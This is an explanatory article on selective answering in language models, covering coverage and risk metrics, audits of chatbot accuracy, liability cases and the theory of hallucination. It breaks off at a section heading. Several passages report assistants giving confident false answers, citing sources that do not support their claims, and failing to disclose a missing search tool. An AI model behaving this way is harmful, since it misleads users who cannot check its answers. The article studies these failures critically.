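# Trustworthy language model outputs in production, and selective answering as a safeguard

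## What does it mean for a language model to answer selectively?

In selective answering, a system running a language model releases an answer only when a score suggests that the answer is right. Otherwise, it withholds the answer, for instance by replying "I don't know", or hands the question to a person. This is a safeguard where users often cannot check what they read. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the term for question answering. The broader technical term, selective prediction, also covers programs that label images or read printed characters.

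A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The system picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with the high-quality text of the GPT series, the line of models behind ChatGPT. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, but it still produces its answer one token at a time.

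No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Suppose someone asks what year a minor railway bridge opened. The training text contains thousands of sentences about when bridges opened, so the model can easily produce one with a plausible year. The year is probably right if the training text mentioned this bridge often, but the model is likely to give a year in the same assured tone even if the text never mentioned it. Fluency shows that the model has captured the patterns of written language, which are much the same in true and false sentences. Access to a search engine or a company's documents helps because the text the model continues may then include the right year, but the model still produces its answer by prediction.

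A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported, such as a wrong year given for a bridge's opening. A contract summary that mentions a clause the contract does not contain is unsupported, even if such clauses are common. Error is a broader category that also includes tentative wrong answers. If the bridge opened in 1881, the reply "I am not sure, but possibly 1874" is hardly a hallucination, but an evaluation of selective answering will normally mark it wrong.

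Abstention means withholding an answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to partial abstention, where the model declines to answer but then guesses anyway. The survey also counts a cautious answer with a disclaimer, and a list of several viewpoints with no preference among them, as abstention. It treats ignoring the question, or answering a different one without saying so, as a failure to follow instructions instead. Partial abstention is hard to score because a partial answer can still mislead. Some systems therefore apply a cut-off that turns every borderline case into either a full answer or a full refusal, as selective answering in the strict sense does.

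### A model, a confidence score and a selector

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, set out the system in three parts. A model *f* takes a question *x* and proposes an answer *f*(*x*). A scorer *s* attaches a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A selector *g* compares that number with a threshold τ, the score an answer must reach before the system releases it:

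- *g*(*x*) = 1, release the answer, if *s*(*x*) ≥ τ
- *g*(*x*) = 0, abstain, if *s*(*x*) < τ

For example, a customer asks a retailer's assistant whether a warranty covers water damage, and the model drafts "Yes, for two years." The scorer gives the draft 0.62, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so instead of the draft, the customer sees a message saying that a member of staff will reply. If the score had been 0.81, the customer would have read the draft word for word. The selector decides which drafts to send but doesn't correct them, so any gain in reliability comes entirely from the drafts it withholds.

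The score can come from the model's own token probabilities, from a percentage that the model writes beside its answer, or from a separate program. Wen and colleagues define it as a function of the question and the answer together. This makes sense because a model that draws its tokens at random can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Some researchers apply the same logic to an uncertainty score, where lower is better. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) release an answer when its uncertainty score is at or below τ.

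*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) requires only that a confidence score put answers in a useful order, so the score need not be a probability. If a scorer gives every right answer between 0.31 and 0.33 and every wrong answer between 0.28 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.305 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones, even though the scores make no sense as probabilities. Luo and colleagues point out that a score can also be calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, while any threshold on it may still let wrong answers through and hold right ones back.

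Because the model, scorer and selector are separate, an operator can add a scorer and selector to a finished model without changing it. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this with their image classifiers. The operator can then raise the threshold to release fewer answers, with a smaller share of errors among them if the score ranks answers well. The risk-coverage curve plots this tradeoff.

### Coverage and selective risk

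Two numbers describe what a selective system does. Coverage is the share of all questions for which the system releases an answer. Selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes both in plain counts. With *N* questions, *C* correct released answers and *E* released errors:

- coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*
- selective risk = *E* / (*C* + *E*)

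Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Without a selector, users receive all 100 answers and the error rate is 30%. If a selector releases only 60 of the answers and 54 of those are right, the error rate users see falls to 10%.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Withheld | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| All | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Coverage is 60/100, or 60%. Selective risk is 6/60, or 10%, a third of the original error rate. The model itself is no better than before; the error rate fell because the selector withheld 24 of the 30 wrong answers. It also withheld 16 correct answers, which reduced the number of correct answers reaching users from 70 to 54 and left the people who asked those 16 questions worse off than they would have been without the safeguard.

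A selector that picked 60 answers at random would release about 42 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so selective risk would stay at about 30%. Withholding answers reduces risk only if the score separates likely errors from likely successes. A perfect score would allow the system to release all 70 right answers and none of the wrong ones. The selector in the example falls between these two cases.

Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A system that always abstains makes no errors, but its coverage is zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that rejecting every input trivially achieves zero risk, while *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* calls the risk of such a system undefined, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A system that releases every answer has 100% coverage, and its selective risk is the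 model's ordinary error rate. The error rate also depends on the denominator. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets six wrong, the errors are 10% of the released answers but 6% of the questions asked. A product report that gives 6% as the error rate makes the answers look more dependable than users will find them.

The formal definitions replace counts with averages over every question the system might receive. If *P* is the distribution of questions and correct answers, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then coverage is the expected value of *g*(*x*) under *P*. Selective risk is the expected value of ℓ · *g*(*x*), divided by coverage. As El-Yaniv and Wiener remark, both are unknown because *P* is unknown, so a test can only estimate them. The 10% in the example is a rough estimate, because six errors in 60 released answers give a standard 95% interval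 of about 4% to about 20% for the true selective risk.

To choose a threshold, the operator needs an objective. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts two ways to state one. In the cost-based model, the operator assigns penalties to errors and abstentions, then looks for the rule with the lowest expected penalty. If a right answer gains 1 point and an abstention gains 0, the selector in the example is worth using when a wrong answer loses more than two-thirds of a point, because it gives up 16 right answers to avoid 24 wrong ones. In the bounded-improvement model, the operator sets a maximum acceptable selective risk, say 10%, and maximizes coverage within that limit.

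Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to set a maximum error rate, because it is often hard to assign meaningful penalties to errors and unanswered questions. Their example is an autopilot, where the designer would have to decide how bad it is to disengage and give the wheel back to the driver, compared with misjudging a turn. Their preference seems right for many products, but an operator who chooses a maximum of 10% rather than 2% has still weighed errors against unanswered questions, without writing the penalties down.

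### Reasons to withhold an answer

A system may abstain for reasons other than a low chance of being right. Wen and colleagues group the reasons into three kinds. The model may lack the knowledge or ability to answer. The question may be unclear ("Is it open on Sunday?" when nobody has named a shop), impossible for anyone to answer (next month's lottery numbers), or supplied with documents that contradict one another. Or answering may conflict with human values or policy, as with requests for dangerous instructions, somebody's private data or a program's personal opinions. In their survey's formal definition, a system rates all three from 0 to 1, with 0 the worst, and abstains if any rating is 0. The designer chooses the rule for other ratings, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds.

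Selective answering deals chiefly with the limits of the model, but it also covers unanswerable and unclear questions. A definite reply to a question with no right answer is an error, and a good selector would hold it back. However, a confidence score may miss these questions. Wen and colleagues caution that answerability is hard to express in terms of a model's confidence. A question that rests on a false assumption could closely resemble thousands of ordinary ones, so the reply would score well. A system may need a separate check on the question before the model drafts a reply.

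Selective answering does not include refusals for safety. Accurate instructions for making a poison are a correct answer, and a sound confidence score would rate them highly; the reason to withhold them is the harm they could do. A fair measurement of selective answering leaves out forbidden questions, because counting them makes the results harder to interpret. If policy forbids an answer to 10 questions in every 100, coverage cannot rise above 90% however good the selector is, and the selective risk on the other 90 does not measure whether the policy was sensible.

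### From cheque readers to language models

The idea of answering selectively is much older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design (reprinted in the 1977 anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*) for a machine that read magnetic-ink numerals on cheques and other business documents, and rejected a character if its signal was ambiguous. Chow ranked a misreading as worse than a rejection and a rejection as worse than a correct reading, because an undetected error was the most serious outcome. He proposed to judge machines by their error rate at a given rejection rate. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the two rates. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the "reject option" to this later paper, while El-Yaniv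 and Wiener trace it to the earlier one. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification", formally defined coverage and risk, and studied the trade-off between them in the idealised case where some available classifier makes no mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the method to deep neural networks, the family to which language models belong. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the network's five best guesses would miss the correct label in no more than 2% of the images it accepted, while it accepted almost 60% of them. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) applied the method to questions about text, many of them unlike those in the model's training data. A separately trained scorer let the system answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with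 48% for a selector that used the model's own probabilities. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) fits today's language models into the same scheme, with the answering model as the predictor and the decision to abstain as the reject option. Chow's machine chose from a short list of characters, so a reading was plainly right or wrong, but a language model writes free text, so somebody must first decide what counts as a right answer.

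## Why is trustworthy output treated as a condition for deployment?

Trustworthy output means answers that a person can act on without checking each one. Many researchers and fact-checkers treat it as a condition for deployment, meaning the use of a language model in a product or service that other people depend on. The organisation offering the service, called the deployer, often did not develop the model. An airline or a council, for example, usually pays to use one made by somebody else. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) argue that governments need evidence of accuracy before they adopt language models to answer questions about benefits, tax or immigration, because a wrong answer could do severe harm that nobody notices.

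The argument rests on four claims:

- Most users cannot check the answers they receive.
- They rely too heavily on answers that sound confident.
- One system repeats the same error to many people.
- The deployer has to answer for the errors.

If all four are true, a deployer that releases unreliable answers exposes its users to a hidden risk and itself to a legal one. But the "condition" describes what ought to happen, and deployers have seldom waited to meet it. At the end of January 2026, the UK government announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic to build assistants for public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Majithia and colleagues published their test of such answers a few days later.

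### How often assistants get things wrong

The argument would matter little if wrong answers were rare. Several outside groups have measured how often they occur, but their methods differ enough that each result has to be read separately.

Majithia and colleagues, in a project led from the Open Data Institute in London, copied text from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the UK government's website. They used a language model to turn the text into 22,066 questions with expected answers, phrased the way people ask for advice on Reddit. They put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four ChatGPT models. They used programming interfaces throughout, so they tested the models and not the consumer apps.

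A language model graded each answer by splitting it into claims and comparing each claim with the expected answer. The score combines precision, the share of claims that the expected answer supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1. For example, if eight of an answer's ten claims are supported and the expected answer has ten facts, the score is 0.8. The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. The models almost never abstained. Their abstention rates ranged from zero for Qwen3-32B to 1.37% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, and only Kimi's rate was clearly higher than the error rate of the program that detected abstentions. Answers with disclaimers did not count as abstentions.

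The average scores don't show how bad the worst answers were. OpenAI's o3 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. Based on the published spread, at least three-quarters of its answers scored above 0.85, while the worst quarter averaged less than 0.5. The model abstained on only one of the 500 sampled questions, so it answered nearly every question in that worst quarter, where a selector would have been useful.

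These scores are not error rates, because a true statement missing from the expected answer counts as unsupported, and the models typically made between 5 and 17 more claims than the expected answer contained. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, was also a small model and one of those being tested, though the researchers found only minor differences when they compared samples of its verdicts with human judgments. The individual errors are perhaps better evidence than the averages. The Open Data Institute reported that Llama 3.1 8B said a court order was essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, advice that would cause a parent needless expense and worry. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

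*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers from AI assistants. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, in 14 languages, and their journalists assessed the answers.

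That well-known figure covers several kinds of problem, not only false answers. Sourcing was the largest category, with significant problems in 31% of answers, such as a citation that did not support the claim or no source at all. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20%. Gemini raised the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. The broadcasters had also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which made sourcing a harder test than for an ordinary question, and they have an interest in how assistants treat their work. Even so, significant accuracy problems in one answer out of five are a lot for a news service.

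The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. In selective answering terms, coverage was above 99%, and selective risk was about 20% if a significant accuracy problem counts as a wrong answer. An earlier round of BBC research had found a refusal rate of 3%. As refusals fell, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant problem also fell, from 51% to 37%. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its questions in August 2024 and to none a year later, while their rate of false information nearly doubled. NewsGuard attributes the increase partly to chatbots answering more questions. But the chatbots had also begun to search the web during that year, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from answering more questions and how much came from reading worse sources.

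Some of the earlier caution had little to do with a model's confidence in its answers. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), in *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, collected 300 responses to 100 questions about the 2024 UK general election. Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity generally answered. Google had a policy of restricting election questions, and such a policy blocks easy questions as well as hard ones.

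The most recent of these audits is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The charity's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some answers presented old figures as current, or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

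In *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports that DeepSeek, one of the five chatbots tested, still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Another, Gemini, was asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals of 1 August. Full Fact's study used only 22 questions, so it cannot give a general error rate, but repeating them daily exposes errors that a single test would miss.

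### What the laboratories report about their own models

The companies that run these assistants see far more real questions than any auditor. OpenAI publishes some of its findings in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing when it is released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, describes tests on three sets of difficult prompts: one representing ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, one of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and one of hard medical, legal and financial questions.

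A separate language model with web access looked for factual errors in the answers. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. These shares differ greatly for long answers. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a response with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error. A company that reported only the rate per claim would make its product look much safer than it is for people who read whole answers.

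GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on all three sets than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the high-stakes questions and about 30% on the other two sets. These are big improvements, but a deployer most needs the absolute error rate, and a 60% cut could take that rate from 10% to 4% or from 50% to 20%. OpenAI plots the absolute rates but warns that they do not reflect how often errors occur in production, because it chose prompts likely to cause errors.

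For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, OpenAI again used conversations that users had flagged. It measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, and the later GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. OpenAI also ran a test closer to abstention, in which it gave each model a task that normally requires a web search but made the search tool unavailable. It then counted how often the model's final message failed to mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

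OpenAI is reporting on its own products with its own grader, and there are two more reasons for caution about the flagged conversations. A set built from the failures of older models may make a new model look better than it is, since some of those failures happened by chance and would not recur even if the model had not improved. Users can also flag only the errors they notice. A woman who believes the wrong answer about her maternity grant has no reason to report it, so the errors that most concern Majithia and colleagues are the least likely to enter the test.

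### Whether users can check an answer

People often ask an assistant questions because they don't know the answers, which makes it hard for them to judge the responses. The consumer organisation Which? found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, but it isn't for UK residents, who don't need a visa. Copilot wrongly claimed that passengers always get a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. Both answers sound like ordinary travel rules, so someone who doesn't know the actual rules has little reason to doubt them.

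Users can look the answer up themselves, but that takes time, and saving time is most of the reason for asking an assistant. Citations should make checking faster, but only if they lead to the right evidence. In the EBU study, journalists found links to pages that did not exist and sources that did not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of these "ceremonial citations" because they gave an impression of research without supporting the text. The EBU also cites an American survey in which only 24% of people who get news from chatbots said they found it easy to tell what was true.

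The start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, as The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported in May 2026. Forum AI said the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If so, readers who use an answer's appearance to decide whether to check it will check the wrong answers. But Forum AI graded the responses with its own AI model, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked to see the underlying data. The pattern might also arise simply because longer answers with more citations contain more claims that could be wrong.

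The claim doesn't hold for every user. An accountant can spot a wrong tax deadline, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. Checking is also easier when the answer is short and one official page settles the question. The claim is strongest for people with a personal problem outside their own expertise, and there are many of them. A Which? survey reported by TechRound found that 51% of UK adults use AI to search for information. One in five of the users surveyed turned to it for medical matters, one in six for financial guidance and one in eight for legal questions.

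### Confidence and over-reliance

Being unable to check an answer does more harm when people accept it without suspicion, as they often do according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Computer Weekly quotes the report's finding that "even leading models continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates". The report also concludes that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, either because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own.

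Survey results on trust are less uniform. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35. In the Which? survey, nearly half of users, and 65% of frequent users, said they trusted the information to a great or reasonable extent. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* puts trust at 14% among people who ever use AI and 43% among those who use it every day to find facts. The percentages are not comparable because the questions differ, but both Which? and YouGov found more trust among heavier users.

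In YouGov's survey, 21% of people who said they encountered hallucinations fairly or very often rated their trust in chatbots at six or higher out of ten, compared with 35% of those who said they rarely or never did. One in nine daily users said they had never encountered one. Given the error rates in the audits, it seems likely that many of these users had believed a hallucination, though the survey can't confirm this and some may ask only easy questions. Trust was lower among people who noticed errors more often, but the errors people notice may be a small share of those they receive.

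Controlled experiments are better evidence than surveys of what people do with an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers and asked how likely each was to be right. Participants who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

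In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave medical questions to 404 people, some of whom could see responses from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When a response opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

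Both experiments support the claim that confident wording leads people to rely on wrong answers. They also weaken the case for withholding answers, because they show that an honest expression of doubt can reduce this reliance while still giving the user something to work with. But the system has to express doubt about the answers that warrant it, and the audits found little sign that assistants do this. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that chatbots used the same confident tone whether their information was correct, out of date or about something that had not yet happened. BBC evaluators complained that assistants filled gaps with explanation where a good journalist would have said that nobody knew.

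### One system, many users

A human adviser who gets a benefit rule wrong misleads their own clients, but a language model that gets the same rule wrong can mislead everyone who asks about it. Suppose 200 advisers each give wrong answers 5% of the time, on different subjects, while a model is always wrong on the same 5% of subjects. The total number of wrong answers may be the same, but a claimant who consults a second adviser will probably get the right answer, while one who asks the model again will not. And if the subject the model gets wrong is a rule about carers, all of the harm falls on carers.

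The EBU study contains evidence of such clustering. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. With about 90 answers to each question, chance could not produce so wide a spread. Some errors also appeared in more than one language. Two American astronauts had spent just over nine months in orbit, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When Finnish and Portuguese journalists separately asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied in both languages that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction.

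Different models can also make the same error, so checking one chatbot against another may not catch it. Several chatbots in Full Fact's test gave £8.86 as the weekly payment for asylum seekers, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. This may be because the old figure still appears on many web pages.

But models do not repeat every error. England last won a major football tournament in 2025, when the women's team won the European title. Asked for the year, several of the chatbots Full Fact tested said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. Asking again would at least have revealed that the answer was unstable. Centralisation also has an advantage, because a developer that finds a systematic error can correct it for every user at once, while a government department would have to retrain all 200 advisers. But somebody has to find the error first, and the people best placed to do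 so are often users who cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

Volume adds to the problem even if errors occur at random. A service that handles a million questions a day with a 1% error rate gives 10,000 wrong answers a day. That rate would be excellent by the standards of the audits, but no complaints department could deal with the consequences if most of the wrong answers concerned medicines or rent arrears.

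### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a death in his family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the same website stating that Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. When Moffatt applied, the airline refused, and he brought a claim.

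Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning roughly that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave him false information, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

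The decision supports the claim that deployers are responsible for errors, but it is a narrow precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and its rulings do not bind courts. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. The tribunal required reasonable care, but did not require the chatbot to be right every time or to decline questions it might get wrong. A deployer could meet that standard in several ways, such as limiting the chatbot to approved text. Selective answering might help a deployer show that it took care, but it might also count against the deployer if there were records of the system giving an answer a low confidence score and releasing it anyway.

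The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before anyone suffers a loss, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that employers use to select job applicants. A general assistant that only explains a benefit is not automatically high-risk. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

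These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 15 sets no maximum error rate and does not mention abstention. A provider whose system withholds four answers in ten could declare 90% accuracy, and the figure would be correct for the released answers. The article does not expressly require the provider to state coverage as well, so a buyer would need to ask for it. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much, and can disregard or override that output.

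The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the problem as a matter of risk management. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists hallucination among 12 risks, under the name "confabulation". NIST suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a system's output before the system is released and while it is in use. The profile is voluntary.

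The tribunal, the AI Act and NIST all call for deployers or providers to take accuracy seriously, but let them choose the method. None of them prescribes abstention, so a company that wants to withhold doubtful answers must justify that decision by its results rather than by a legal requirement.

### When an unreliable model is good enough

Some people reject trustworthy output as a general condition for deployment because an unreliable tool can be useful if its errors do little harm or a competent person catches them. Which? provides some support for this view, since it found too many inaccuracies for comfort when it tested AI tools but also judged them very useful for basic research. Someone looking for a birthday present or a first list of books on a subject loses little from a bad suggestion. A general ban on unreliable answers would take away a useful tool without protecting anyone from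 serious harm.

A simple calculation shows how much the use matters. Let *b* be the time that a right answer saves, *c* the time lost when somebody acts on a wrong one, and *e* the error rate. If nobody checks the answers, the system saves time on average when

(1 − *e*)*b* > *ec*, or equivalently *e* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

If a right answer saves five minutes and a wrong one wastes 20, a model saves time overall as long as its error rate is below 20%. If the question concerns a benefit claim, and a wrong answer leads to 40 hours of forms and appeals, the error rate must be below about 0.2%. The same model could easily meet the first requirement and miss the second by a wide margin. Time is also a poor measure of some losses, such as a missed diagnosis.

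Checking answers can make an unreliable model useful. Suppose a programmer uses a model that is wrong 30% of the time. A right answer saves 30 minutes, and a wrong one wastes two hours if it gets into the finished program. Without checks, the programmer loses an average of 15 minutes per answer. With a five-minute test that catches 95% of the errors and rejects no right answers, the programmer instead saves about 14 minutes per answer. This is a good reason not to demand the same accuracy from a coding assistant as from a public benefits service.

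The weak point in this example is the assumption that the programmer catches 95% of the errors. Checking is worthwhile only if the programmer catches more than about 56%, and a person who over-relies on confident answers may not. Errors are easy to catch when a program fails visibly, but properly checking a plausible summary of a 200-page contract could take as long as writing it. So having a human reviewer is not enough to justify using an unreliable model. The deployer has to know what share of errors the reviewer catches, which is hard to measure because missed errors tend to go unrecorded.

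Majithia and colleagues accept that a model that abstains too often is of little use to citizens, who must then find the information themselves. If the alternative is a helpline with a two-hour queue, withholding a draft that is probably right may leave someone worse off. A reasonable error limit should therefore depend on both the harm a wrong answer would cause and what the person would do without an answer.

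The person weighing the benefits and risks may not be the one harmed by mistakes. A company that replaces a call centre with a chatbot keeps the savings, while its customers bear most of the harm from wrong answers. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it will accept a higher error rate than its customers would. Liability shifts some of the losses back to the company, but only when a customer discovers the error, can prove what the chatbot said, as Moffatt could with a screenshot, and thinks the claim is worth the trouble.

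## Why do language models answer when they do not know?

In the audits by the Open Data Institute and the European Broadcasting Union, assistants declined fewer than 2% of questions, although they got many of the rest wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this habit to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, leads it to make false statements about facts it had no way to learn. Later, developers compare and adjust models using tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores better than abstaining. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026.

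"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example about its co-author Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for his birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### How pretraining produces false statements

Language models repeat falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained on error-free text would still generate some errors. Their proof compares generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, meaning free of error. Any language model can be used to judge statements, because it assigns a probability to each one. Statements with a probability above a cut-off are classed as valid, and the rest as errors. A model that judges badly by this method must also generate errors.

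The test of judgment is an imaginary one. Half of its statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors, picked evenly from the set *E* of all plausible wrong statements. *V* is the set of valid statements, and the cut-off is 1/|*E*|, or one divided by the number of plausible errors. The theorem then reads:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

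The generation error rate is the chance that a statement the model produces is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it misjudges. The first correction, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small when possible wrong statements far outnumber right ones. The second, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the source of the training text. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense.

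The factor of two arises because half of the test consists of errors and the other half of valid statements. If the model gives an error a probability above the cut-off, it will generate that error with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, but the error makes up only half of 1/|*E*| of the test. Valid statements that fall below the cut-off make up half as much of the test as of the training source. A calibrated model puts about the same total probability below the cut-off as the source does. Each valid statement there can have a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so most of the rest must go to errors.

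For example, suppose the only plausible statements are 365 sentences giving one person's birthday, one for each day, and the true one never came up in training. The model has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects all 365 sentences. It correctly rejects the 364 false ones, but it also rejects the true one, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No sentence has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

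Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the two cases to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled examples, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the preprint, Vempala raises the objection that a model that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theorem allows for such a model because its δ would be close to 1, unless the training text consisted mostly of that reply. But if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss, the measure of prediction error that pretraining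 minimises. δ is therefore small once training has settled at a minimum.

So the theorem applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining, and it does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Later training can change the probabilities. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the finished model was less so. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though its coverage would be very low.

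### Facts that appear only once

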